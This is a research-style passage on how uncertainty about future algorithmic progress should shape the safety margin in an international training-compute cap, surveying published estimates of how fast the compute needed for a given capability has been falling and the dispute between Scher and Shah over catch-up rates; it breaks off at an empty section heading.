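# How uncertainty about future algorithmic progress should affect the safety margin in a training-compute cap

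## What is the margin in a compute cap, and how does algorithmic progress use it up?

A training-compute cap limits the amount of computation that anyone may use to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers train a model by passing large quantities of data through a network of adjustable numbers and correcting those numbers a little at each step. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes over a whole training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The similar abbreviation FLOPS means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a data centre. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes the two because both appear in discussions of AI rules. Numbers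 of this size are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, so a 100-fold difference is 2 OOM.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists proposals from several groups for international agreements that cap training compute, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A cap fixes the amount of computation, but the capability that a given amount can produce rises every year as researchers find better algorithms and prepare better data. A cap that is safe when it takes effect can therefore become unsafe even if everyone complies with it. Negotiators can allow for this by leaving a margin between the cap and the level of computation they consider dangerous. The margin they need depends on how fast algorithms and data improve, which nobody knows well.

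### Why the cap sits below the danger level

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe, has drafted one of these agreements. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the draft limits compute rather than capabilities. Limiting capabilities would be better in principle, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then a dangerous model may already exist. They can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, and inspectors can check the estimate by monitoring the chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives another reason to act before training. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, and no state can yet prove to a rival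 that it has deleted every copy.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set the cap in the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, at 10^24 FLOP, a little below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. They chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and because they think a cap that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. MIRI accepts, however, that too strict a limit would forgo a great deal of value from harmless systems.

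The margin between the cap and the danger level allows for the chance that the danger level is lower than the experts believe, and for the years of algorithmic progress that will pass before anyone can lower the cap.

### What algorithmic progress does to a fixed cap

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute that a given capability requires. The research organisation Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress", because better data counts as well as better algorithms. In Epoch AI's graph of capability against training compute, a new technique shifts the whole curve to the left, so a developer can reach the same capability with less compute or a greater capability with the same compute. Researchers often express the gain as "effective compute", which is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

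MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it across a range of benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), with about a tenth of the training compute. A factor of ten in seven and a half months is 1.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, or about 40x. The paper also reports that the newer model is more expensive to use because it generates many more words before it answers, which offsets part of the saving.

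A single pair of models can illustrate algorithmic progress but is a poor measure of its speed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over twelve months, that difference implies that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year, but it probably reflects a difference between the two companies.

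Because a cap limits training compute, the more relevant measure of algorithmic progress is how much capability improves at constant compute. Epoch AI points out that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than GPT-3, a 2020 model trained with about the same compute. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units per year. They estimate that if training compute had been frozen, better algorithms and data would still have added about 0.3 units per year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The central estimate is more than half of the actual gain.

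### How long a margin lasts

Let D be the training compute at which danger begins with the algorithms of the day the cap is set, and let K be the cap, both in FLOP. The margin m is the distance between them in OOM:

m = log10(D/K)

Algorithmic progress lowers the danger level and leaves the cap where it is. Write g for the progress rate in OOM per year, so that progress of 10x per year means g = 1. After t years at a constant rate, the danger level has fallen to

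D(t) = D × 10^(−g × t)

The cap stops protecting when D(t) reaches K. Setting D(t) = K and taking logarithms gives t = m/g, the margin divided by the progress rate.

Suppose, for illustration, that danger begins at D = 10^27 FLOP, a figure no study has established. A cap of 10^24 FLOP then leaves a margin of 3 OOM.

| Progress rate | g (OOM per year) | Danger level after two years | Time until 3 OOM are gone |
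|---|---|---|---|
| 2x per year | 0.30 | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | about 10 years |
| 3x per year | 0.48 | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.3 years |
| 10x per year | 1.00 | 10^25 FLOP | 3 years |
| 50x per year | 1.70 | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.8 years |

All four rates have some support. Epoch AI's best guess is 10x per year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The 3x figure comes from older work on language models up to 2023, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) used it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* to show how progress affects inspectors. At 3x per year, a model that needed 10,000 high-end chips in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later. Depending on the rate, the same cap could last a decade or fail in under two years, even if everyone agrees where danger begins.

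The faster algorithms improve, the less time extra margin adds. Lowering the cap by one more OOM, which cuts the largest permitted training run to a tenth, adds 3.3 years if algorithmic progress is 2x per year but only about seven months if it is 50x.

The formula m/g assumes that the rate stays constant. If it changes, the margin has to cover the total progress over the revision interval T, the time the cap must hold before it can be lowered. With g1 as the rate in the first year, g2 in the second and so on, the condition is

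m ≥ g1 + g2 + … + gT

or, for a rate that varies continuously, the integral of g from 0 to T. Take a rate that starts at 0.5 OOM per year, roughly 3x. If it stays there, a margin of 3 OOM lasts six years. If the rate doubles every year, the margin is gone after two years and nine months. If the rate halves every year, total progress never exceeds 1 OOM and the margin never runs out. The starting rate is the same in all three cases, so an accurate measurement of present progress would not tell the negotiators which of them they faced.

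Delay before the cap takes effect also uses up margin, because the danger level keeps falling during negotiations. MIRI imagines its agreement coming into force one to two years after publication. If algorithmic progress is 10x per year, a two-year delay uses 2 of the 3 OOM before enforcement begins. Negotiators who rely on an old estimate of D have to count progress from the date of that estimate.

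Unlike algorithmic progress, cheaper chips do not reduce the margin, because they do not change how many operations a dangerous model needs. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows by about 1.3x per year. This growth makes a training run at the cap easier to afford and to hide.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The rate g in these formulas applies to a capability that no model has yet had, if the cap has worked. Most measurements instead track how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls after some model has achieved it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* calls this catch-up progress and separates it from frontier progress, in which better algorithms and data help models reach capabilities beyond those of any existing model.

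Developers who are catching up have advantages that developers at the frontier lack. They can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation) or use the larger model to write training data. They also know the goal is attainable because the first model exists, and its methods may leak or be published. The developer of the first dangerous model would have none of this help. Epoch AI illustrates the limit of distillation with a hypothetical case in which no one has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Distillation would let smaller runs match the existing models, but it would not help a run of 10^25 FLOP surpass them.

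This suggests that catch-up rates overstate how fast the danger level falls. But if additional compute brings rapidly diminishing returns at the frontier, better algorithms could be worth more there than anywhere else. Frontier progress is also much harder to observe. Measuring it directly would require training a very large model with old methods and comparing it with a new one, which developers have little reason to pay for. Researchers usually run small experiments and extrapolate instead.

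Both catch-up and frontier progress matter under an agreement. The MIRI draft lets people keep using models from before the agreement, including those above 10^24 FLOP. Developers working under the cap could learn from these models and recover capabilities that larger runs had already reached, perhaps quickly. To go further, they would need frontier progress. If one developer trained a dangerous model, by cheating or by luck, catch-up progress would determine how soon others could reproduce it with a permitted amount of compute.

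### Two kinds of uncertainty about the rate

Even the past rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from 3x to 60x per year. The 3 OOM margin in the worked case would last 6.3 years at the lowest rate and 1.7 years at the highest. The rate is hard to measure because companies often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, and the choice of statistical method can change the estimate several-fold. More data and better experiments could narrow the range.

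It is unclear whether algorithmic progress will continue at its past pace. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured gain came from the growth of training runs, because a few important methods save more compute in larger runs. An effective cap would end that growth. It might also slow research itself, although *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that caps alone are unlikely to do so dramatically. But Scher and Thiergart warn that AI systems could take over part of the research and speed it up. Trends in AI have also shifted recently. According to Ho and colleagues, a straight-line forecast of frontier capabilities made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the following year, probably because companies had begun to train models to reason at length before answering.

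A forecast must include both uncertainties, so its range should be wider than that of the measurements behind it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates progress of 16x to 60x per year for 2023 to 2025, depending on how the data are averaged. It forecasts 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. If the rate then stayed constant, a margin of 3 OOM would last 1.3 years at 200x per year and 10 years at 2x.

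The danger level D is also uncertain, possibly more so than the rate of progress. Developers can use small runs to predict how well a larger model will predict text, but MIRI points out that nobody has a reliable way to turn that into a forecast of dangerous abilities. There is also no settled way to count FLOP. In Epoch AI's example of distillation, the language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its larger teacher, BERT, with 3% of the compute, excluding the compute used to train BERT. A rule that included it would show no saving, since the two runs together used about 103% of BERT's compute.

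Taking D and the counting rule as given isolates the effect of the progress rate. If danger begins at 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27, the margin is 1 OOM smaller than planned for as long as the cap stands. An error in the progress rate, however, grows every year. If negotiators plan for 3x per year and the true rate is 10x, the margin is half an OOM too small after one year and 2.6 OOM too small after five.

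## How fast has the compute needed for a given capability been falling?

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress mainly from existing models, using each model's release date, capability score and estimated training compute. Their estimate is the part of the improvement over time that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity growth, as the economic growth left after accounting for measured inputs.

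Researchers have two main ways to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability has been falling. They fit lines through the models that reached that capability with the least compute, or they fit an equation that relates compute, time and performance across many models. The central estimates of the decline range from about 3x to 60x per year, or 0.4 to 1.8 orders of magnitude.

### Fitting lines through the least-compute models

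The line method has five steps:

1. Choose a capability level, such as a score of 40 on a benchmark index.
2. List the models that reach this level in order of release.
3. Keep only those that needed less training compute than every earlier model on the list.
4. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fit a straight line. The slope is the progress rate at that capability level, in OOM per year.
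5. Repeat this for other levels and combine the slopes.

Aaron Scher of MIRI used this method in his 2025 analysis of catch-up progress, which covers models released from 2023 to 2025. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks at the time. He drew a line for every fifth point on the index. The median slope was 1.21 OOM per year, or 16x. He also calculated a weighted mean of 1.76 OOM per year, or 57x, which he rounds to 60x. It gives more weight to levels with many models and none to the highest levels, which had very few.

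Much of the gap between 16x and 60x comes from the line for an index score of 45, which has a slope of 4.48 OOM per year, or about 30,000x. Without it, the weighted mean would be 1.39 OOM per year, or about 25x, while the median would hardly change. The line begins with xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same range with far less compute by Scher's estimate. Scher points out that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. The line stays steep without Grok 3, but it covers less than seven months, so its yearly rate is an extrapolation. The lines for scores of 30, 35 and 40 each cover less than nine months.

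Ho and colleagues applied a similar method in an appendix to their 2025 benchmark paper. They divided their capability scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide and fitted a line wherever at least three models had successively lowered the compute needed. Across the ten bands, the compute needed fell by 2x to 400x per year, with a median of about 10x. Two bands that meet at a capability of 1.2 gave 3x and 400x. They regard this as a rough check on their main estimate, because so few models determine each line.

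They also measured how fast capability rose among models with similar training compute, within a factor of about 1.4 of a reference level. The median gain was 0.4 units per year, but estimates at individual compute levels ranged from 0.1 to 1.6. This rate is close to the quantity that matters under a cap, and the data determine it just as poorly.

### Fitting a statistical model

The other method uses all the models, including those that set no efficiency record. The researcher assumes an equation for how compute and time affect performance, then finds the parameter values that best fit the data.

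Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made the best-known estimate of this kind. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted the next piece of text in standard collections, including one drawn from Wikipedia. They started from a known scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error L to its size and the amount of its training text:

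L = E + A/P^a + B/W^b

P is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters), W is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text became. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from data. To include algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues replaced P and W with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially over time:

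P_eff = P × e^(p × Y)  and  W_eff = W × e^(w × Y)

Algorithmic progress changes a model's effective parameter count, P, at a continuous yearly rate p, and its effective training data, W, at a rate w. If p is positive, a model of fixed size performs like a larger one as the years pass. Training compute is roughly 6 × P × W, so effective compute grows at the rate p + w and doubles every ln 2/(p + w) years.

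They tried about 90 versions of this equation and tested each by how well it predicted the results of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given capability halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7x reduction per year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. It is the source of the "3x per year" common in later work. Pooling the ten best versions gives nearly the same central estimate but a far wider interval of 1.6x to 256x per year, so the narrower interval depends on having chosen the right equation.

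This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It ends in 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Ho and colleagues also warn against extending the trend over long periods. The trend implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute from 2014 to 2023, but no pair of models in their data shows a saving as large as 10,000-fold.

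In their main analysis from 2025, Ho and colleagues used a simpler equation and recent benchmarks:

C = k × ln F + b

One estimate uses the equation C = k ln(F) + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, and b represents the quality of its algorithms and data. The value of k determines how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. It was estimated by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, which share a training recipe. Three families had enough data, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each. Their average k, 0.168, was then used to calculate b for every model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 per year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, per year.

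The result depends heavily on k. Suppose the best models gain 0.55 capability units per year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and training compute grows 4x per year, the historical rate used in the 2024 paper. With k = 0.168, a developer using unchanged methods would need about 26 times as much compute (e^(0.55/0.168)) to gain 0.55 units. Extra compute supplies only 4x, so algorithms and data must account for the remaining 6.6x. The same calculation gives about 4x with k = 0.20, the estimate from LLaMA 2, and about 24x with k = 0.12, the estimate from LLaMA 3.1. Ho and colleagues report rates of 4x and 20x for these two families, and a full range of 1x to 50x per year across all three. They trust the LLaMA 3.1 figure less but found no strong reason to exclude it.

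They also estimated k from all models with known compute instead of from single families. This gives a higher k and lower rates of 2.7x to 3.5x per year, but the estimate is biased because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the fit attributes some of the gain from algorithms to compute. Estimating the effects of compute and release date together in an ordinary regression gives 20x per year, with a 95% interval of 7x to 40x. Those two effects are also hard to separate this way, because compute rose over time.

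*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The paper compares models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with most of the time horizons inferred from other benchmarks. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The paper uses this relationship to calculate how much of the growth in time horizon extra compute explains, and attributes the rest to algorithmic progress. The resulting rate is about 3.5x per year, close to the 2024 estimate despite the different measure of capability. It relies on only two model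 families and assumes that time horizon depends only on effective compute.

### Typical models and the most efficient ones

The estimates differ partly because the two methods measure different things. The line method follows the most efficient model at each capability level, while a statistical model can also estimate how a typical model improves. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured both in one data set in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*

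One study analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its equation has separate terms for training compute, release period, developer and individual model. The release-period term represents shared progress, meaning gains available to developers in general. The study found that shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by 7.5x between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The midpoints of these periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the reduction is roughly 3.5x per year. However, progress was very uneven across the three periods, with all of the gain appearing between the first and second.

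The fall is much larger when measured by the least training compute used to reach a modest score, 15% after correcting for random guessing. Among major developers, this minimum fell 50-fold over the sample period. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, which averages about 36x per year over two and a half years and lies between Scher's two results.

Differences in efficiency between developers and between their models help explain why these falls exceed shared progress. Among smaller models, some developers need up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score. Even within one developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. A trend line through the models that needed the least compute for a given score therefore reflects unusually efficient developers and, within them, unusually efficient models.

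The most efficient developer matters more than the average one for a compute cap, because one developer is enough to produce a dangerous model below the limit. If negotiators estimate the danger level from an average company's methods, they will set it too high for the most efficient one. However, a lasting advantage of 61x lowers the danger level once, by 1.8 OOM, and doesn't make it fall faster each year. The 8,000-fold fall is also for a modest capability that larger models already had. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues find that more training compute explains the entire improvement in the top score, and that shared progress contributed only modestly.

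### The estimates side by side

The table converts each estimate to OOM per year, the unit of the progress rate g in the margin formula.

| Source | Data and method | Estimate per year | Interval or range | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012–2023; statistical model of text prediction | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x (95%) | 0.43 (0.25–0.80) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025: main analysis | 38 benchmarks; effect of compute estimated from three model families | 6x | 1x–50x (across families) | 0.78 (0–1.70) |
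| The same paper: regression | Compute and release date estimated together | 20x | 7x–40x (95%) | 1.30 (0.85–1.60) |
| The same paper: lines | Ten capability bands | 10x (median) | 2x–400x (all bands) | 1.00 (0.30–2.60) |
| Scher, 2025: median | Models from 2023–2025; lines at 12 index levels | 16x | 2x–30,000x (all lines) | 1.21 (0.32–4.48) |
| Scher, 2025: weighted mean | The same lines | 57x | none given | 1.76 |
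| Scher, 2025: forecast | Judgement from his own and earlier results | 20x | 2x–200x (80%) | 1.30 (0.30–2.30) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | METR time horizon; two model families | 3.5x | 2x–40x (95%, as listed by Epoch AI) | 0.54 (0.30–1.60) |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | 809 models, 2022–2025; shared progress only | about 3.5x (7.5x over 1.6 years) | none given | 0.54 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Anson Ho's judgement from the literature | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) | 1.00 (0.30–1.70) |

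The intervals in the table measure different kinds of uncertainty. A 95% interval from a regression is valid only if the regression equation is correct. The ranges across lines or model families show how much the estimate changes with the data chosen. Only Scher and Epoch AI's Anson Ho give intervals, both 80%, that are meant to cover everything they are unsure about. Secondary accounts also differ from the papers. For example, Epoch AI lists 1.5x to 64x for the 2024 estimate because it recalculated the interval with updated data. It also gives Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate as 3x.

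Most of the estimates for recent years are higher than the 2024 paper's, but this is weak evidence that progress has sped up, because they use different measures of capability and most include some gains from post-training. The 2024 paper tested whether the rate had changed at various dates. It found a pronounced difference only around the start of 2017, after which progress was faster, but its data were too sparse to detect smaller changes.

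Prices provide a separate check. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen by 5x to 10x per year. Among openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed about 3x per year to algorithms. Scher took this as only a small reason to lower his own estimate, because running a model and training it have different costs. Epoch AI gets a similar figure, 2x to 5x per year, from its comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b.

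Papers from the second half of 2026, including Barnett's, still rely on these earlier estimates. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models AI-run research using a rate of efficiency progress from the literature, where he finds that estimates differ by an order of magnitude. This rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in his main result, more than all his other inputs combined.

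### Why the estimates are fragile

A handful of models often determine the estimate, even when the data set is large. Ho and colleagues had capability scores for 179 models in 2025, but their main estimate of k uses only 12. Scher's line for an index score of 10 is based on three models, and leaving out one of them can change its slope from 1.85 OOM per year to 0.06 or 7.0, depending on which one.

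Many companies do not publish their training compute, so researchers use outside estimates or leave those models out. Scher's main analysis omits OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, for this reason. The line method is especially sensitive to errors in these estimates because it selects the models that appear to have used the least compute. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates of about 200x per year until he found that a couple of the compute estimates were wrong. Mertens and colleagues used uncertain outside estimates for large proprietary models, but their main conclusions held when they excluded those models.

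Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that major developers report with benchmarks they do not. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported ones, a statistically insignificant difference equivalent to less than three months of progress at the frontier. This suggests training for benchmarks does not explain most of the measured progress, though the test used only 19 benchmarks and would miss a problem common to both groups.

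Researchers disagree about whether to include distilled models in these estimates. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main analysis because the compute for a distilled model's final training run does not include the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. Scher includes them because developers who are catching up can learn from existing models, and he notes that companies often do not disclose whether they used distillation. Including distilled models lowered Ho and colleagues' 2025 result only slightly, from 6x to 5x.

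Post-training is a larger gap, because companies publish so little about the compute they use for it that nobody has measured a reliable trend. Epoch AI found only rough figures, including an informal estimate of 3x per year that Anthropic gave without explanation, and a gain of about 10x from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests. An estimate of progress is too low if it covers only pre-training, and too high if it counts the higher scores from post-training but omits the compute used to get them. Scher thinks post-training used less than a tenth of the pre-training compute for most models in his data, but he names Grok 4 as an exception. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question, which none of the training figures include. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models from their main data partly for this reason.

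Many statistical estimates assume that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given time. Mertens and colleagues found differences between developers that contradict this. If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, some gains from better methods will be counted as gains from compute, and the estimate of progress will be too low. If companies use extra compute to make up for poor methods, the estimate will be too high. Anson Ho accepts that this is a serious problem for one of his own papers. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than that paper's estimate.

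The choice of sample can change the result just as much. When Mertens and colleagues restrict their regression to major developers, their coefficients imply shared progress of only about 2.2x over the whole period, which is not statistically different from no progress. For the larger half of those developers' models, the coefficients imply about 51x. The estimate is higher because these larger models' scores rose more over the period at a given amount of compute, and because extra compute raised their scores only about half as much. When extra compute raises scores less, the same gain over time corresponds to a larger saving in compute, as in the calculation with k.

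Nearly all these estimates also assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but laboratory experiments cast doubt on this. Versions of the 2024 paper's equation without this assumption fitted the data about equally well.

### The dispute over Scher's estimate

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the 2025 benchmark paper, challenged Scher's analysis soon after it appeared. He argued that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the high result. Many people believe that their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, which would make it easy for later models to match them with less compute. Shah suggested reporting how fast others catch up with these two models separately from how fast they catch up with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

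Scher had already recalculated his lines leaving out one model at a time. Llama 3.1-405B helped set only one line, and another model influenced that line more. When he then removed both models entirely, the weighted mean fell from 57x to 44x per year and the median stayed at 16x. Shah agreed that his claim had been incorrect, but he still thought this was a significant change from removing two models. He preferred the median because outliers affect it less.

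Shah still considered the method unreliable. Individual trend lines gave rates from 1.15x to more than 19,000x per year, depending on the capability level and on which compute estimates Scher accepted, and some exceeded a billion when Grok 4 was included. Shah thought an estimate so sensitive to choices that should not matter could not support a precise conclusion. He also expected it to be too high, because newer models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks or seen their questions, and because reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use, but he thought the absence of many proprietary models probably made it too low. Overall, he agreed with Scher that 3x per year is too low for catch-up progress.

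Scher replied that his forecast has a wide interval because he had little confidence in any particular number. But even the lower results were generally above the 3x he had previously believed. He saw reasoning training as a real algorithmic improvement, and argued that the cost of running a model matters less for catastrophic risk because a dangerous task may be cheap once a model can do it.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and Shah both forecast how little compute a model would need to score at least 65 a year later. Scher forecast 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah forecast about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. He took Scher's data at face value for this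 forecast and said that the measure would probably overstate what he considers catch-up progress.

The deadline has passed, but current index scores alone cannot settle the question. The forecasts refer to the index as it stood in late 2025, and Scher expected its mix of benchmarks to change. If harder tests replace easier ones, a model that would have scored 65 on the old version will score lower on the new one. A fair comparison would require running the old tests on the small models of 2026, or rescoring DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the new version and finding the model that matches it with the least training compute. Either approach would also need a reliable estimate of the matching model's training compute. Even then, the result might not favour either forecast. Shah's interval lies entirely within Scher's, so a figure between 6 × 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be consistent with both.

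## Could progress slow when data runs short or training compute stops growing?

Estimates of past algorithmic progress come from years when developers kept increasing both training compute and data. An effective cap would stop training runs from growing, and the supply of human-written text is finite. If past progress depended on growth in compute or data, the danger level would fall more slowly under a cap than those estimates suggest, and the same margin would last longer.

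### Savings that grow with compute

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the link with compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to trace the 22,000-fold saving implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper to particular inventions. They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a model at a time to measure its contribution. They varied components of small Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, such as the optimiser (the procedure that updates the model's adjustable numbers) and the method of encoding word order, and measured the compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error.

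Most changes gave a gain of less than 2x. The separate gains multiply to 21.7x, which includes the switch from an older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), to Transformers. But a model with all the changes was only 7.9x more efficient than the LSTM, so the gains partly overlap. Other studies' estimates for three more improvements, including better training data, raise the total to about 76x, which is still roughly 290 times too small.

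Scale can explain most of this gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reduce its error to a fairly high level, and 29 times as much to reduce it to a lower one. Later refinements to the Transformer showed almost no such pattern, as a modern version and one with older components improved with compute at nearly the same rate.

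Another gain that depends on scale came from changing how developers divide compute between a model's size and the amount of training text. Influential advice from 2020 put too much of any extra compute into size. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" study found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. The correction matters more as training runs get larger.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that the switch to Transformers reduces the compute needed by 352x, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7x and everything else by 2.6x. The total is about 3,360x, or 2.1x per year from 2012 to 2023. The first two changes, whose savings depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the same inventions might save only about 20x, or 1.3x per year.

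### How one invention can look like yearly progress

If an invention's advantage grows with compute, adopting it once can produce what looks like steady progress. In the experiments, each design's error above an unavoidable minimum followed the equation

error = A × F^(−α)

where F is training compute and A and α are constants for that design. Gundlach and colleagues estimated α at 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so Transformers improve faster as compute increases. To match a Transformer trained with F, an LSTM needs compute proportional to F^(0.093/0.067), or about F^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as F^0.39.

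Suppose developers switch to Transformers in year 0, when the advantage is 100x, then increase training compute 4x per year and invent nothing else. The advantage grows by a factor of 4^0.39, or about 1.7, each year that compute grows. In the last column, a cap stops compute growth after year 2.

| Year | Training compute without a cap | Advantage over an LSTM without a cap | Advantage with a cap from year 2 |
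|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 100x | 100x |
| 1 | 4x | 171x | 171x |
| 2 | 16x | 293x | 293x |
| 3 | 64x | 502x | 293x |
| 4 | 256x | 860x | 293x |

Comparing each year's model with an LSTM would show algorithmic progress of 1.7x per year, although the algorithms had not changed since year 0, while comparing it with the first Transformer would show no progress. Gundlach and colleagues give a real example, the mixture-of-experts model, which is a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each piece of text. Its advantage over LSTMs rises by about 63% per year as compute grows, but they assume its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2x.

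The margin formula already accounts for present methods, because D is the danger level with the algorithms available when the cap is set. D therefore already includes whatever those methods gained over LSTMs as training runs grew, and only new methods or better data can lower it further.

New methods can still be valuable under a cap, though, and their effect on the margin depends on how much compute they save in a run at the cap. On the fitted curves, a developer limited to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP throughout the 2010s would have gained the full 352x from switching to Transformers. A comparable discovery under a cap at that level would use up 2.5 orders of magnitude of margin at once. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress comes in rare jumps between long periods of small refinements. If so, the margin could shrink a lot within a single revision interval even if the average rate of progress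 is low.

James Tillman applies these findings to caps in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. Using higher totals from an earlier version of the paper, he calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Tillman therefore argues that a hard cap such as MIRI's 10^24 FLOP would work better than the usual estimate of 3x algorithmic progress per year implies. Another Forethought article, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), suggests that progress might be half as fast without growth in training compute. If progress slowed from 1 OOM (10x) per year to 0.5 OOM per year, a margin of 3 OOM would last six years instead of three.

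But the 13-month figure is specific to 10^18 FLOP, as Tillman points out. At a higher fixed level, the switch to Transformers would have saved more, and progress over the same years would have been faster. Tillman also gives a reason progress might not slow. If each scale has its own set of useful methods, past discoveries are weak evidence of how many remain at the next scale. This matters most for a cap above today's largest training runs, because a cap below them would confine developers to scales they have already begun to explore.

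### How strong the evidence on scale is

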